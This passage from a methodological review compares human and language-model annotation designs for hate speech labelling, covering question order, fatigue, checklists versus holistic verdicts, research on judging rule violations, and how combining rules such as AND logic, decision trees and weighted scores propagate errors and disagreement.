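The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, although they could have ticked two. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough. Alternatively, seeing both labels together may have made people think harder about the difference between them. Kern and colleagues could not separate these two explanations. They also always listed hate speech first on that screen, and regret not including a version with the options reversed.

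If satisficing is the cause, a checklist of ten conditions with the instruction "tick all that apply" would probably get fewer yeses than ten separate questions that each require an answer.

Kern and colleagues also compared each tweet's majority label across layouts. Krippendorff's alpha between layouts ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. This disagreement cannot all be attributed to the layouts, because different people labelled the tweets in each one, and a majority of three can easily change when three other people answer. The experiment did not run any layout twice with separate groups, so it did not measure how much two groups would disagree when using the same layout.

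The study's classifiers suggest that much of the disagreement between labels from different layouts was ordinary disagreement between individuals. The researchers trained BERT, a language model often used for classifying text, on the labels from each layout. The models' hate speech predictions agreed with one another much more than the labels did, with alphas of 0.75 to 0.84. Training on thousands of answers averages out many individual quirks, so the predictions should have differed more if the models had learned very different concepts of hate speech from the different layouts. Models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. Kern and colleagues found no layout clearly superior and recommend using a mixture.

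### Order and fatigue

Annotators applied the hate speech label slightly more often when that question came first. The rates were 29.6% against 28.2% with two screens per tweet, and 33.5% against 31.8% when annotators went through all the tweets twice. Asking about offensive language first increased the use of that label only when annotators went through the tweets twice.

Kern and colleagues report that an earlier experiment, described in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), produced a larger effect. Annotators called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about it second. The share they called offensive was about the same whether the question about offensive language came first (33.8%) or second (35.4%).

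A single screen produced the highest share of offensive labels in the 2022 study, 40.0%, but the lowest in the 2023 study. Layout affected labels in both studies, but not consistently enough for a project to correct for it by adding a fixed number of percentage points.

Fatigue could explain part of the order effect. Annotators who went through the tweets twice used the second label less often than annotators who were given that label first. Kern and colleagues suspected boredom but had not tested for it. A later study that did, summarised in *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), found that annotators became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on. The effect was small but statistically significant.

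Fatigue cannot easily explain the gap between the two layouts that alternated the questions tweet by tweet, because it would affect both labels about equally. Annotators who have just called a tweet offensive may feel they have already objected to it, and so be less inclined to label it hate speech too.

Both effects could be stronger with a checklist. Fifty texts require 50 holistic labels, but 500 answers with a ten-question checklist. If the questions always come in the same order, annotators may answer yes too rarely to the last ones because of their position. Changing the order between annotators would spread this effect across the questions but not remove it.

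Another risk of follow-up questions is that annotators may answer incorrectly to avoid them. Kern and colleagues note that survey respondents sometimes do this to make a survey shorter. In the Maltese scheme, annotators had to answer more questions about a comment if they called it negative but not if they called it neutral, so anyone in a hurry had a reason to choose neutral.

### Seven language models and twelve task designs

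Language models do not get bored, but the way researchers set a task affects their labels too. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models under 12 task designs. The designs combined three choices:

- whether the model labelled hate speech and offensive language in separate calls, or in one call with either label first
- whether it saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six
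- whether it had to state its confidence

The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, which made it possible to distinguish repeatability from stability. A model is repeatable if it gives the same labels when only the run changes, and stable if it gives the same labels when the researcher chooses another reasonable design.

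Across the hate speech and offensive language labels combined, median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs, 0.76 between designs and 0.54 between models and the human majority. The table gives each model's mean kappas, then an estimate of how the share of items it labelled as hate speech changed when it gave both labels in one call, offensive language first, instead of in separate calls.

| Model | Repeated runs | Between designs | With human majority | Change in hate speech share, one call v separate |
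|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 | −5.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 | +1.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 | +11.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 | +4.9 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 | +7.5 |

Llama 4 gave almost identical labels when it was rerun with the same prompt, but its labels changed considerably between designs. A researcher who ran it three times with one prompt and found a kappa of 0.97 could easily conclude that the labels were dependable. GPT-5.4 was the most stable of the seven models, and splitting the task barely changed the share of tweets it labelled as hate speech. Mistral Large 3 labelled far more tweets as hateful when it gave both labels together.

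The 0.54 agreement with the human majority is less poor than it looks. Kern and colleagues' groups of annotators agreed with one another at alphas of only 0.48 to 0.60 on hate speech in the same tweets (they agreed more on offensive language), so no labeller, human or machine, could closely match all of the groups.

The choice of model and design can greatly change estimates of how common hate speech is. The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of the two. For an estimate based on 3,000 tweets, random sampling alone would give a margin of error of about ±1.7 percentage points. Including the variation from runs, designs and models widens it to ±17.7 points.

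Reiter and colleagues also compared this spread with the spread in human labels. The five hate speech percentages from Kern and colleagues' layouts have a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Nobody asked those annotators how confident they were, so the fair comparison is with the six model designs that had no confidence question. Their standard deviation is 5.1 points, or 1.9 times the human figure. For offensive language, the standard deviation is 4.6 points for the models and 3.3 for the annotators. Even this comparison is imperfect, because only the model designs included batches of six tweets.

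Models also reacted differently to the designs than people did. Putting both labels on one screen lowered people's use of the offensive label by about six points, but putting both in one call raised the models' use of it by 2.7 points. People called more tweets hate speech when that question came first, while models, on average, did so when it came second. A team that tests its questions on people therefore still has to test them on the model it plans to use.

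Asking a model how confident it is does not replace such a test, and can itself change the labels. Asking lowered the share of tweets labelled hate speech by one point on average, and by 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Low confidence did help identify the tweets whose hate speech label changed between designs, with an AUC of 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Testing a checklist directly

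Kern et al. and Reiter et al. split two category labels across screens or model calls, but did not test a checklist of conditions. Under every layout and design, "hate speech" remained a single overall judgement, with no separate questions about whether the text targeted a protected group or was derogatory. The results therefore cannot show whether such questions raise agreement, but they do show that researchers running a checklist study could easily mistake an effect of layout for an effect of the questions.

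Researchers could test the effect of a checklist on people directly by randomly assigning annotators to use either a holistic label or a checklist on the same texts. Both groups would need the same definition, scope notes and examples, because Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines alone can raise agreement on holistic labels. The researchers would decide how to combine the checklist answers into a label before seeing any answers, vary the order of the questions, and exclude careless annotators by the same standard in both groups. They would also need several hundred texts, including many borderline ones, and several annotators for each text.

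Some of the checklist group should also give their own verdict after answering the questions, since people who give the same answers may still disagree about whether a text breaks the rule. To measure accuracy as well as agreement, the study would need gold labels from experts who had used neither method, because labels produced with either one would be biased towards it.

The closest recent study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), looks at comments under German political parties' TikTok videos. In a pilot, ten annotators read guidelines and answered one question about each comment, whether it was anti-immigrant. Their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa = 0.175), and many had trouble separating criticism of immigration policy from hostility towards immigrants.

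The researchers kept the guidelines but replaced the single question with two. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy? If so, does it portray these groups negatively, through hostility, stereotypes, deportation rhetoric or blame for social or economic problems? A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes.

| Krippendorff's alpha | 200 comments, six annotators each | 950 comments, three annotators each |
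|---|---|---|
| Refers to immigrants or immigration | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Portrays them negatively | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Verdict | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The rise from 0.175 to between 0.43 and 0.49 is large, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison with new annotators, not a randomised experiment. Hakimi and colleagues also dropped two of the eight new recruits after a qualification round. One had failed attention checks. The other had passed them but agreed very little with the rest on the second question, and removing someone for disagreeing automatically raises agreement.

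Agreement on the verdict is almost identical to agreement on negative portrayal, because a comment can hardly portray immigrants negatively without referring to them. The first question therefore adds little once someone has answered yes to the second. The checklist still left the difficult part of the judgement, whether the portrayal is negative, as a single question. Any real improvement may have come from spelling out in that question what negative portrayal includes.

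The two questions helped locate disagreements. All six annotators agreed that a comment saying the far-right AfD party was against criminal Ukrainians referred to immigrants, but they split 4–2 on whether it portrayed them negatively. Annotators still differed in strictness. One labelled 65% of the comments about welfare and economic competition anti-immigrant, while another labelled only 18% of such comments anti-immigrant.

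Hakimi and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 comments with one question and then with two. It labelled 30.2% anti-immigrant with one question and 21.8% with two. They think the share fell because splitting the question stopped the model from flagging comments just for combining immigration vocabulary with a negative tone.

The two prompts also used different definitions. The single-question prompt counted opposition to immigration policies and calls for stricter borders as anti-immigrant, while the second question in the two-question prompt was about how groups were portrayed. This difference alone would lead a model that followed both prompts faithfully to flag fewer policy complaints with the two-question prompt. Human annotators confirmed 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 flagged using two questions and 49% of those it flagged using one, but the annotators had answered the same two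 questions, which gave the two-question prompt an advantage.

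## Whether ticking conditions gives the same verdict as judging the rule

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people report features more readily than they report rule violations. If a forum bans threats, a person deciding whether a comment contains a threat and another deciding whether it breaks the rule are logically answering the same question. Checklists rely on this equivalence to convert answers about conditions into a verdict about a rule.

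### Features and verdicts

The researchers wrote four rules. An item breaks a rule if it has any one of three features.

| Dataset | Items | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photos of outfits, for an office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal | Photos of food, for a school meal policy | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
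| Pet | Photos of dogs, for an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comment | Comments from internet discussions, for a forum | Negative about a sensitive characteristic; threatening; obscene |

The forum's full rule excludes a comment if it contains "negative comments about race, sexual orientation, gender, religion, or other sensitive personal characteristics", is "threatening to a person, group, or organization", or uses "obscene language".

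Each dataset has 2,000 items. The annotators were 3,373 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and 20 people from each group labelled each item. One group (268 people for Comment) never saw the rule. Their instructions asked them to "identify some attributes", and they answered yes or no for each of three features. The researchers counted any yes as a violation. The other group (258 people for Comment) read the rule, said whether each item broke it, and then answered yes or no for the same three features as reasons.

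Balagopalan and colleagues call the first group's labels descriptive and the second group's normative. Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for labels that express an annotator's own opinion.

The feature group's answers implied more violations in all four datasets.

| Dataset | Average gap per item, in either direction | Average excess of violations in the feature group |
|---|---|---|
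| Clothing | About 10 points | Under 8 points |
| Meal | About 20 | 15 to 20 |
| Pet | About 20 | 15 to 20 |
| Comment | About 10 | Under 8 |

The last column is the safer measure. If a fifth of people would call a comment a violation, two random groups of 20 will typically differ on it by about ten points by chance alone. These differences mostly cancel out in the last column, but not in the one before it.

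The researchers also tested each item separately, and the two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. The test used a 5% threshold, so chance alone could produce the 3.5%. The evidence for comments is therefore a small average shift across 2,000 texts, not clear disagreement on particular comments.

The groups differed most on meals that divided the feature group. They differed significantly on 63% of meals with at least 20% disagreement within that group. Comments did not follow this pattern. The groups differed on 4.9% of uncontested comments, compared with 3.5% of all comments.

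### Models trained on the two kinds of label

For each dataset, Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models on the feature group's labels and others on the rule group's. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the photos and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They tested all the models on unseen items, counting the rule group's verdicts as correct. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items.

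The researchers compared this loss with the effects of other defects in training data. Switching from rule labels to feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. By that estimate, a team whose annotators judge the rule directly could reach the same accuracy with 5% to 50% as many labels.

On the Comment dataset, switching from feature labels to rule labels improved ALBERT's accuracy by 5.5%. Keeping the feature labels and switching to BERT, a larger model, improved it by only 2.1%. But accuracy varied a lot on this dataset, and the gap was not statistically significant on every test. The violation rates predicted by the two kinds of model also differed, by 13.5% for comments that mention men and 14.6% for those that mention women. These differences are larger than the gap in the labels themselves, perhaps because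 a model that has to output yes or no turns a slight tendency into a definite answer.

Models trained on the rule group's verdicts had an obvious advantage because those verdicts were also the gold labels. If the feature group's labels had been the standard, the ranking would probably have reversed. The result measures how much worse models do when they are trained on one kind of label and deployed on the other, but it doesn't show which kind is right. Balagopalan and colleagues prefer the rule group's labels because they think the aim is to reproduce human judgement.

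### Why people judging the rule find fewer violations

MIT News quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens" (*Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*). The paper suggests that people give borderline cases the benefit of the doubt because wrongly finding a violation may harm another person, whereas wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes the dog.

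There is good evidence that people avoid calling something a "violation" when they don't want to blame the person who did it. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw (2015) told participants about people who break a rule through no fault of their own, such as Doreen, who drives at 60 miles per hour in a 55 zone because her speedometer is faulty. Of the participants who had correctly answered questions about the facts, 92% said the rule-breaker should not be criticised, and only half agreed that the conduct was in any sense incorrect. A new group was asked simply whether the person broke the rules, and 56% said yes. When the options were "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", 91% chose the first. Many of those who say no evidently know that the person broke the rule, and mean that they don't blame the person for it.

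This explanation fits the labelling experiment only loosely. Doreen has a detailed excuse, which a comment on a screen usually lacks. When Turri and Blouw said only that a chess player had taken too long over a move or had been tricked about the time limit, 93 of 95 participants said he broke the rules. The gap in the labelling experiment was also larger for meals and dogs, where there is hardly anyone to blame, than for clothes and comments, which reflect directly on a person. Reluctance to blame should produce the opposite order. This comparison is not decisive, though, because "high sugar content" in a photo leaves more room for doubt than "obscene language" in a text.

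A second explanation is that people read a rule in light of its purpose. Legal philosophers have argued about this since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller disagreed over an imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. Hart thought the wording settled ordinary cases such as cars. Fuller asked whether the ban would cover an army truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. Researchers in experimental jurisprudence now put such cases to ordinary people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) surveys the field.

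Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, used rules such as a ban on shoes in a flat, meant to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand new shoes breaks the text but not the purpose, while a barefoot visitor with muddy feet breaks only the purpose. Across four rules, participants had an estimated 62% chance of finding a violation when a case broke only the text, and 22% when it broke only the purpose. People therefore give more weight to the wording, but often find no violation even when a case plainly breaks it.

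A rule's purpose doesn't fully explain people's verdicts either. Another of their rules banned dogs from a restaurant to stop them bothering customers. Participants thought a quiet dog in a handbag and a guide dog equally unlikely to bother anyone (2.6 and 2.5 on a seven-point scale). Yet 90% said the quiet dog's owner broke the rule, against 48% for the guide dog's owner. The text and purpose are the same in both cases, so something else must explain the difference, such as sympathy for the owner or the custom of exempting guide dogs.

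*Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) separated purpose from morality by giving some rules an evil purpose. One family, for example, banned touching outsiders to protect its "racial purity". Agreement that someone had violated a rule rose by two points on a seven-point scale when they had acted against a good purpose, but did not change significantly when they had acted against an evil one. In another experiment, every rule had a good purpose, but some of the people who broke a rule's wording had also behaved badly in an unrelated way. One was a blind man who mistreated his guide dog. Agreement that these people had broken the rule averaged 4.4, compared with 2.6 for those who had behaved well.

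Participants might simply have been using the question about the rule to express disapproval, so Flanagan and colleagues let people rate blame separately. The effect on cases that broke only the text shrank but did not disappear (4.7 against 4.1). *Rule is a dual character concept* also reports results that conflict with the idea that such verdicts only convey blame, and argues that people have two senses of "rule", one descriptive and one normative.

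The rule group may have found fewer violations because they considered the rule's purpose. Balagopalan and colleagues had picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the rule group had many chances to excuse a technical breach and few to condemn something the wording missed. But a third group answered the feature questions after learning what the features were for, which for comments was judging whether a text was "respectful". The gap with the rule group remained in every dataset. The added context made no significant difference to the answers for meals and dogs, and it raised the share of comments with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%. Knowing the purpose is apparently not enough to make people lenient when they are only reporting features.

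The third possibility, that feature questions are worded more broadly than the rule, cannot easily explain this experiment, because both groups judged the same features. The groups might have applied different standards, but that would have made the rule group stricter, since a medium-sized dog is more likely to seem large for a flat than large for a dog. Broad wording is a more plausible cause in ordinary projects. For example, a question about "negative comments about religion" covers criticism of a doctrine, but a ban on attacking believers does not.

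For 11 of the 12 features, the rule group was also less likely to report that the feature was present, so its members were not finding the same features as the other group and then excusing them. In a further check on part of the data, giving the verdict before or after answering the feature questions made no significant difference. Knowing that a rule was at stake seems to have mattered more. If so, annotators who fill in a checklist with the rule in front of them may reach much the same verdicts as annotators who judge the rule as a whole.

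### Mercy or inconsistency

Only the Comment dataset is relevant to hateful text, and only one of its three features, negative comments about a sensitive characteristic, is close to hate speech. An obscene joke about the weather or a threat against a bank also breaks the rule. The published averages combine all three features, so the gap of under eight points might come largely from swearing.

The answers are also combined differently. In Comment, a single yes is enough for a violation, so one over-generous answer changes the verdict, whereas a hate speech checklist normally requires both a protected target and an attack. A holistic label is also not quite the same as the rule group's verdict. Annotators can take "Is this hate speech?" as a request for a description, with no consequences for the writer, which gives them less reason to be lenient.

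If annotators judging a hate speech rule are more lenient than a checklist, one possible explanation is that they make exceptions the checklist does not include. For example, someone might write, "A man on the bus called me a filthy immigrant." Read literally, the post contains a negative comment about origin, but most people would see that a rule against abuse is not meant to silence its victims. A checklist will exempt the post only if the person who wrote the checklist foresaw such cases, as Girón and colleagues did by asking whether the speaker endorses the message.

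The opposing view is that this leniency is inconsistency, and that a checklist removes it. Participants split almost evenly on the guide dog case, so annotators would have very low agreement on a dataset full of such cases. The experiments by Flanagan and colleagues also give reason to doubt that leniency goes to those who deserve it under the rule, since how a man treats his dog has nothing to do with whether dogs may enter a restaurant. An annotator could similarly excuse an insult because the writer seems likeable or shares the annotator's politics.

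Verdicts also depend on haste. Flanagan and colleagues made some participants answer within four seconds, and others wait at least 15 seconds and explain their answer. When a case broke only the rule's text, 52% of the hurried group found a violation, against 67% of the others. When it broke only the rule's purpose, 43% of the hurried group found a violation, against 26% of the others. Annotators who rush would therefore be more lenient towards posts that break only a rule's text and harsher towards posts that break only its purpose.

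In a two-player game described in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022), players who had an incentive to match each other's verdicts but could not communicate also read rules more literally. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* gives the research example of a zero-tolerance alcohol law meant to prevent accidents. A driver who has used mouthwash breaks the law's text, while one who has taken ecstasy breaks only its purpose. People can easily agree on which driver the wording covers, though they may disagree about which is worse.

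The labelling experiment cannot settle this dispute, because it measured how lenient each group was on average, not how far its members agreed. Leniency doesn't reduce consistency if everyone excuses the same posts. The results for individual comments count slightly against such shared leniency, since there was no sizeable class of comments that one group labelled as hate speech and the other clearly did not. But with 20 people in each group, only a gap of roughly 20 to 30 points on a single comment would have been significant, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

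A project can also ask annotators separately whether a post meets the definition of hate speech and whether its writer should be excused. When Turri and Blouw first let participants say that someone had broken the rules unintentionally, 83% then agreed that the person had broken the rules, compared with 56% of those asked only whether the person had broken them. Struchiner and colleagues found that asking about moral blame alongside the rule raised agreement that a purely technical breach was a violation from 3.5 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Moral judgement would probably still have some effect on answers about the definition, as it did when Flanagan and colleagues asked about blame separately, but reviewers could see which posts annotators had wanted to excuse.

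## Combining the answers about one text into a verdict

Two projects can collect identical answers about a post and still reach opposite verdicts if they combine the answers differently. The combining rule can be fixed logic set in advance, a decision tree learned from labelled texts, or a score with a threshold.

### Fixed logic

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, present HateDecide, which compares models that answer one question about a text with the same models answering several. They wrote a rule for each of four datasets, based on its documentation, and froze the rules before testing. For Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain and HateCheck the rule is:

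hate = targeting AND abuse

In the Measuring Hate Speech version, the targeting question is whether the language is directed at someone because of actual or perceived innate characteristics, and the abuse question is whether it conveys prejudice-driven hostility or malice. For HateCheck, both answers must concern the same target, so abuse aimed at someone else in the same text does not count.

The Dynamically Generated dataset needs a longer rule:

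hate = intent AND (support OR (scope AND hostile conduct))

Intent means the writer is expressing the hostility or support, not reporting or rejecting it. Scope means the text is aimed at people because of a vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against identity. Men, white people and heterosexuals as such are excluded. A single question identifies both support and hostile conduct. It has six options: none, animosity, derogation, dehumanisation, threatening and support, of which the middle four are hostile conduct. Support covers praise for hateful organisations and denial of atrocities.

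Under this rule, "The Klan had the right idea" is hate speech even if the model finds no target, because the scope question doesn't apply to support. Under "targeting AND abuse", the verdict depends on whether the model infers who the victims are. "Men are trash" is derogatory, but the longer rule doesn't label it hate speech because men are out of scope in the Dynamically Generated dataset. The Measuring Hate Speech rule does, since sex is an innate characteristic.

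The six-option question allows only one answer, so when a post fits two options, the verdict can depend on which one the model picks. For example, a post that praises the Klan and also insults men is labelled hate if the model picks "support" and not hate if it picks "derogation".

Fixed rules can also follow a statute. von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, uses one for Germany's law on incitement to hatred:

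incitement = attacking action AND suited to disturbing the public peace AND protected target

An attacking action is either incitement to hatred or a call for violent or arbitrary measures. The target can be a listed group, a section of the population, or an individual attacked for belonging to one. One post von Cossel discusses calls ethnic Germans a subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out. It calls for violence, and Germans are a national group, so it meets two of the three conditions. But von Cossel concludes that an attack on the majority does not threaten the public peace in the way the law requires, so the post is not punishable. Under this rule, the dispute over whether dominant groups deserve protection becomes part of the question about public peace.

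### A learned decision tree

xList-Hate's ten yes/no answers can form 1,024 different profiles (2 to the power of 10). Girón and colleagues deliberately wrote no rule for turning a profile into a verdict. Datasets follow different and often unstated definitions, they argue, so any fixed rule would fit some of them badly. They train a decision tree on each dataset instead.

To build the tree, a program finds the question that best separates the hateful training texts from the others, splits the texts by their answers, and repeats this within each group. The final groups, called leaves, must each hold at least 1% of the training texts. To label a new text, the program follows the text's answers down to a leaf and assigns that leaf's majority label.

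For example, the published tree, trained on Measuring Hate Speech with answers from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, gives the comment that women "ain't shit" the verdict "hate". The tree starts with Q3, on slurs and stereotypes. The model had answered yes, so the comment goes to Q9, on whether the speaker endorses the message. The answer is yes again, and the path continues through Q7, on threats (no), and Q4, on dehumanisation (yes), before ending at Q5, on scapegoating (no).

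Girón and colleagues print five such paths:

| Comment | Answers on the path, in order | Verdict | Training texts in the leaf with that label | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women "ain't shit" | Slur yes, endorsed yes, threat no, dehumanising yes, scapegoating no | Hate | 60% | Hate |
| A racial slur and the word "dirty" | The same five answers | Hate | 60% | Not hate |
| A song lyric with slurs and a killing | Slur yes, endorsed no, threat yes | Not hate | 51% | Hate |
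| A sexual insult and threat to one person | Slur no, threat yes, endorsed yes, scapegoating no, dehumanising no | Not hate | 52% | Not hate |
| Critics of the police are "lunatics" | Slur yes, endorsed yes, threat no, dehumanising yes, scapegoating yes, exclusion yes | Hate | 57% | Not hate |

The percentages are low. In the leaf for the song lyric, 49% of the training comments were labelled hate speech, so the verdict rested on a very narrow majority. Girón and colleagues credit the checklist with capturing the fact that the singer was not endorsing the words. It did capture this, but on this path a lack of endorsement was barely enough to decide the verdict. These are hard cases, chosen because the checklist disagreed with a model fine-tuned on the dataset, and other leaves may be much purer.

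The tree method also doesn't guarantee that more hostile answers make a hateful verdict more likely, whereas a person writing the rules would probably make sure of it. The "lunatics" comment got yeses for scapegoating and exclusion, while "ain't shit" got a no for scapegoating and never reached the exclusion question. Yet 57% of the comments in the "lunatics" leaf are hateful, against 60% in the other. The gap is small and may be noise.

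### A weighted score

The simplest method is to count the yeses and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose an annotator answers yes to five xList-Hate questions about the post on refugees and bus timetables: it has a protected target, it is derogatory, it contains a stereotype, the poster endorses the message, and it is likely to make refugees feel demeaned. With a threshold of four, the verdict is hate speech. If a second annotator gives the same answers except for a no on the protected target, the total is four and the verdict stays the same. Under a rule that required a protected target, that no would reverse the verdict.

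That tolerance also lets in texts that the definition excludes. A death threat against everyone who voted for some policy could reach four yeses, for insult, threat, incitement and endorsement, without any protected target. Weighting the questions can prevent this. If the target question is worth ten points, the other nine are worth one each, and the threshold is twelve, no text can pass without a protected target and at least two other yeses.

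Kennedy and colleagues estimate their continuous score with a statistical model instead of choosing weights by hand. Their items have several answer options, but for a yes/no item the model reduces to:

log-odds of a yes = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the item − severity of the rater

A rater with a severity of 0, judging a comment with a hatefulness of 1, would have an 88% chance of answering yes to an item on insults with a difficulty of −1, but a 12% chance of answering yes to an item on genocide with a difficulty of 3. A yes on genocide is therefore stronger evidence of an extreme comment than a yes on insults. Hatefulness is a continuous score, so turning it into a verdict still requires a threshold.

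### How errors carry over

Suppose a rule requires two yeses, the model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. A text that meets both conditions gets both yeses with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the rule misses 19% of the texts it should catch, compared with 10% for each question alone. A text that meets only one condition gets both yeses if the model answers that question correctly and the other incorrectly, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

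| Required yeses | Chance that a hateful text passes | Chance that a text failing exactly one condition passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

Adding conditions makes a checklist miss many hateful texts but does little to exclude texts that fail just one condition. It does more to exclude texts that fail several. With two conditions, a text that meets neither passes only 1% of the time.

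The same arithmetic applies when doctors combine medical tests. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, note that AND is also known as the "believe-the-negative" rule and OR as "believe-the-positive". Under OR, where either of two yeses is enough, a text that qualifies on both grounds passes 99% of the time, but a text that qualifies on neither still passes 19% of the time.

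A score allows for more wrong answers than AND does. If a hateful text meets all ten conditions and needs only eight yeses, it passes 93% of the time instead of 35%. But a text that meets only seven conditions then passes 14% of the time, compared with about 0.05% if all ten yeses are required.

With AND, the order of the questions can save work, because a project can stop at the first no. If 20% of texts meet the first of two conditions and the answers are 90% accurate, the project asks an average of 1.26 questions per text instead of two. Stopping early doesn't change the verdicts, but it leaves reviewers without answers to the skipped questions.

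Real models can do much worse than 90%. Von Cossel tested the German rule on 868 posts on which both lay annotators had agreed. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini found 97% of the punishable posts when asked for the verdict directly, but only 14% when it judged each condition separately and the rule combined its answers. A model would also find about 14% if it recognised each of three required conditions 52% of the time, independently of the others. Mistral Large found 89% with the same rule, so the loss depends heavily on how strictly a model answers each question. Von Cossel points out that a single wrong "no" on a required condition makes the rule miss a punishable post, whatever the other answers are.

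A single question can cause most of the errors in the verdicts. Laya, a small decision model in HateDecide, identified 55% of hateful texts in the Dynamically Generated dataset when asked directly, but 28% with the longer rule. With that rule, it missed hateful texts most often because it answered no when asked whether the hostility was intentional.

The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, showed the opposite effect on three of the datasets. With the component questions, they found more hateful texts but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. A rule joined by AND cannot give more yeses than any one of its questions, but it can give more than the direct question, because a model can answer yes to both components and still answer no when asked whether the text is hate speech. Balagopalan and colleagues found a similar pattern in people.

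Splitting the question can therefore make a model stricter or more lenient overall, but the same shift is possible without a checklist. Paschalides and colleagues used 200 labelled texts to choose the score at which each of three models that score their answers should call a text hateful. In nine comparisons, the component questions did significantly better than this adjustment once and significantly worse three times.

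### When errors occur together

Errors on the same text are rarely independent. An annotator who doesn't recognise a coded insult will probably miss both the target and the abuse. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the general formula for two required yeses:

chance that both are yes = (chance of the first × chance of the second) + covariance

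The covariance is positive when the two answers tend to be right or wrong together. If each answer is 90% accurate, a hateful text passes with probability 0.81 under independence. This rises to a maximum of 0.90 if both errors always fall on the same texts, and drops to 0.80 if they never do. With ten required answers, the probability can range from 0 to 0.90, so the figure of 0.35 depends strongly on the assumption of independence.

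When errors are shared, the AND rule therefore flags more of the hateful texts. It can also flag more texts that meet neither condition, because the chance of two wrong yeses can rise from 0.01 to 0.10. Suppose that 0.29% of 100,000 tweets are hateful, the rate in Tonneau and colleagues' audit, and that the rest meet neither condition. If the errors are independent, the rule flags about 235 hateful tweets and 1,000 harmless ones. If they always coincide, it flags 261 hateful tweets and almost 10,000 harmless ones.

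*Rating the Raters* gives reason to expect that language models share tendencies. It had nine models answer the ten Measuring Hate Speech items and estimated each model's severity, meaning its general reluctance to give the more hateful answer on any item. All nine were less severe than the median human annotator. Reversing the order of the items made most of the models more severe, four of them significantly. GPT-OSS 120B changed the most, becoming roughly half as likely to move up to a more hateful answer.

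Asking each question separately, as xList-Hate does, removes one source of shared error, but a model that generally labels text as hostile too readily will still do so across ten separate calls. In *Rating the Raters*, the models' severity stayed largely the same when they answered one item at a time.

The nine models were generally less likely to say yes to dehumanisation, violence and genocide than their overall severity would predict, and all nine were more likely than this would predict to say yes to the overall hate speech item. A checklist built mainly on severe conditions may therefore find less hate speech than a direct question would, even with the same model.

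### How disagreement carries over

Suppose that, on each question, two annotators each answer yes half the time and agree on 90% of texts. Both say yes to 45% of texts, both say no to 45%, and they disagree on the other 10%. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.80.

If two independent questions are joined with AND, each annotator reaches a yes verdict on 25% of texts, and both do so on 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%. They agree on 90.5% of verdicts. But two annotators with these yes rates would agree on 62.5% by chance, so kappa is (0.905 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.75.

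| Questions joined by AND | Agreement on the verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 90.5% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 93.2% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.35 |

Raw agreement rises because more and more verdicts are no, while kappa falls.

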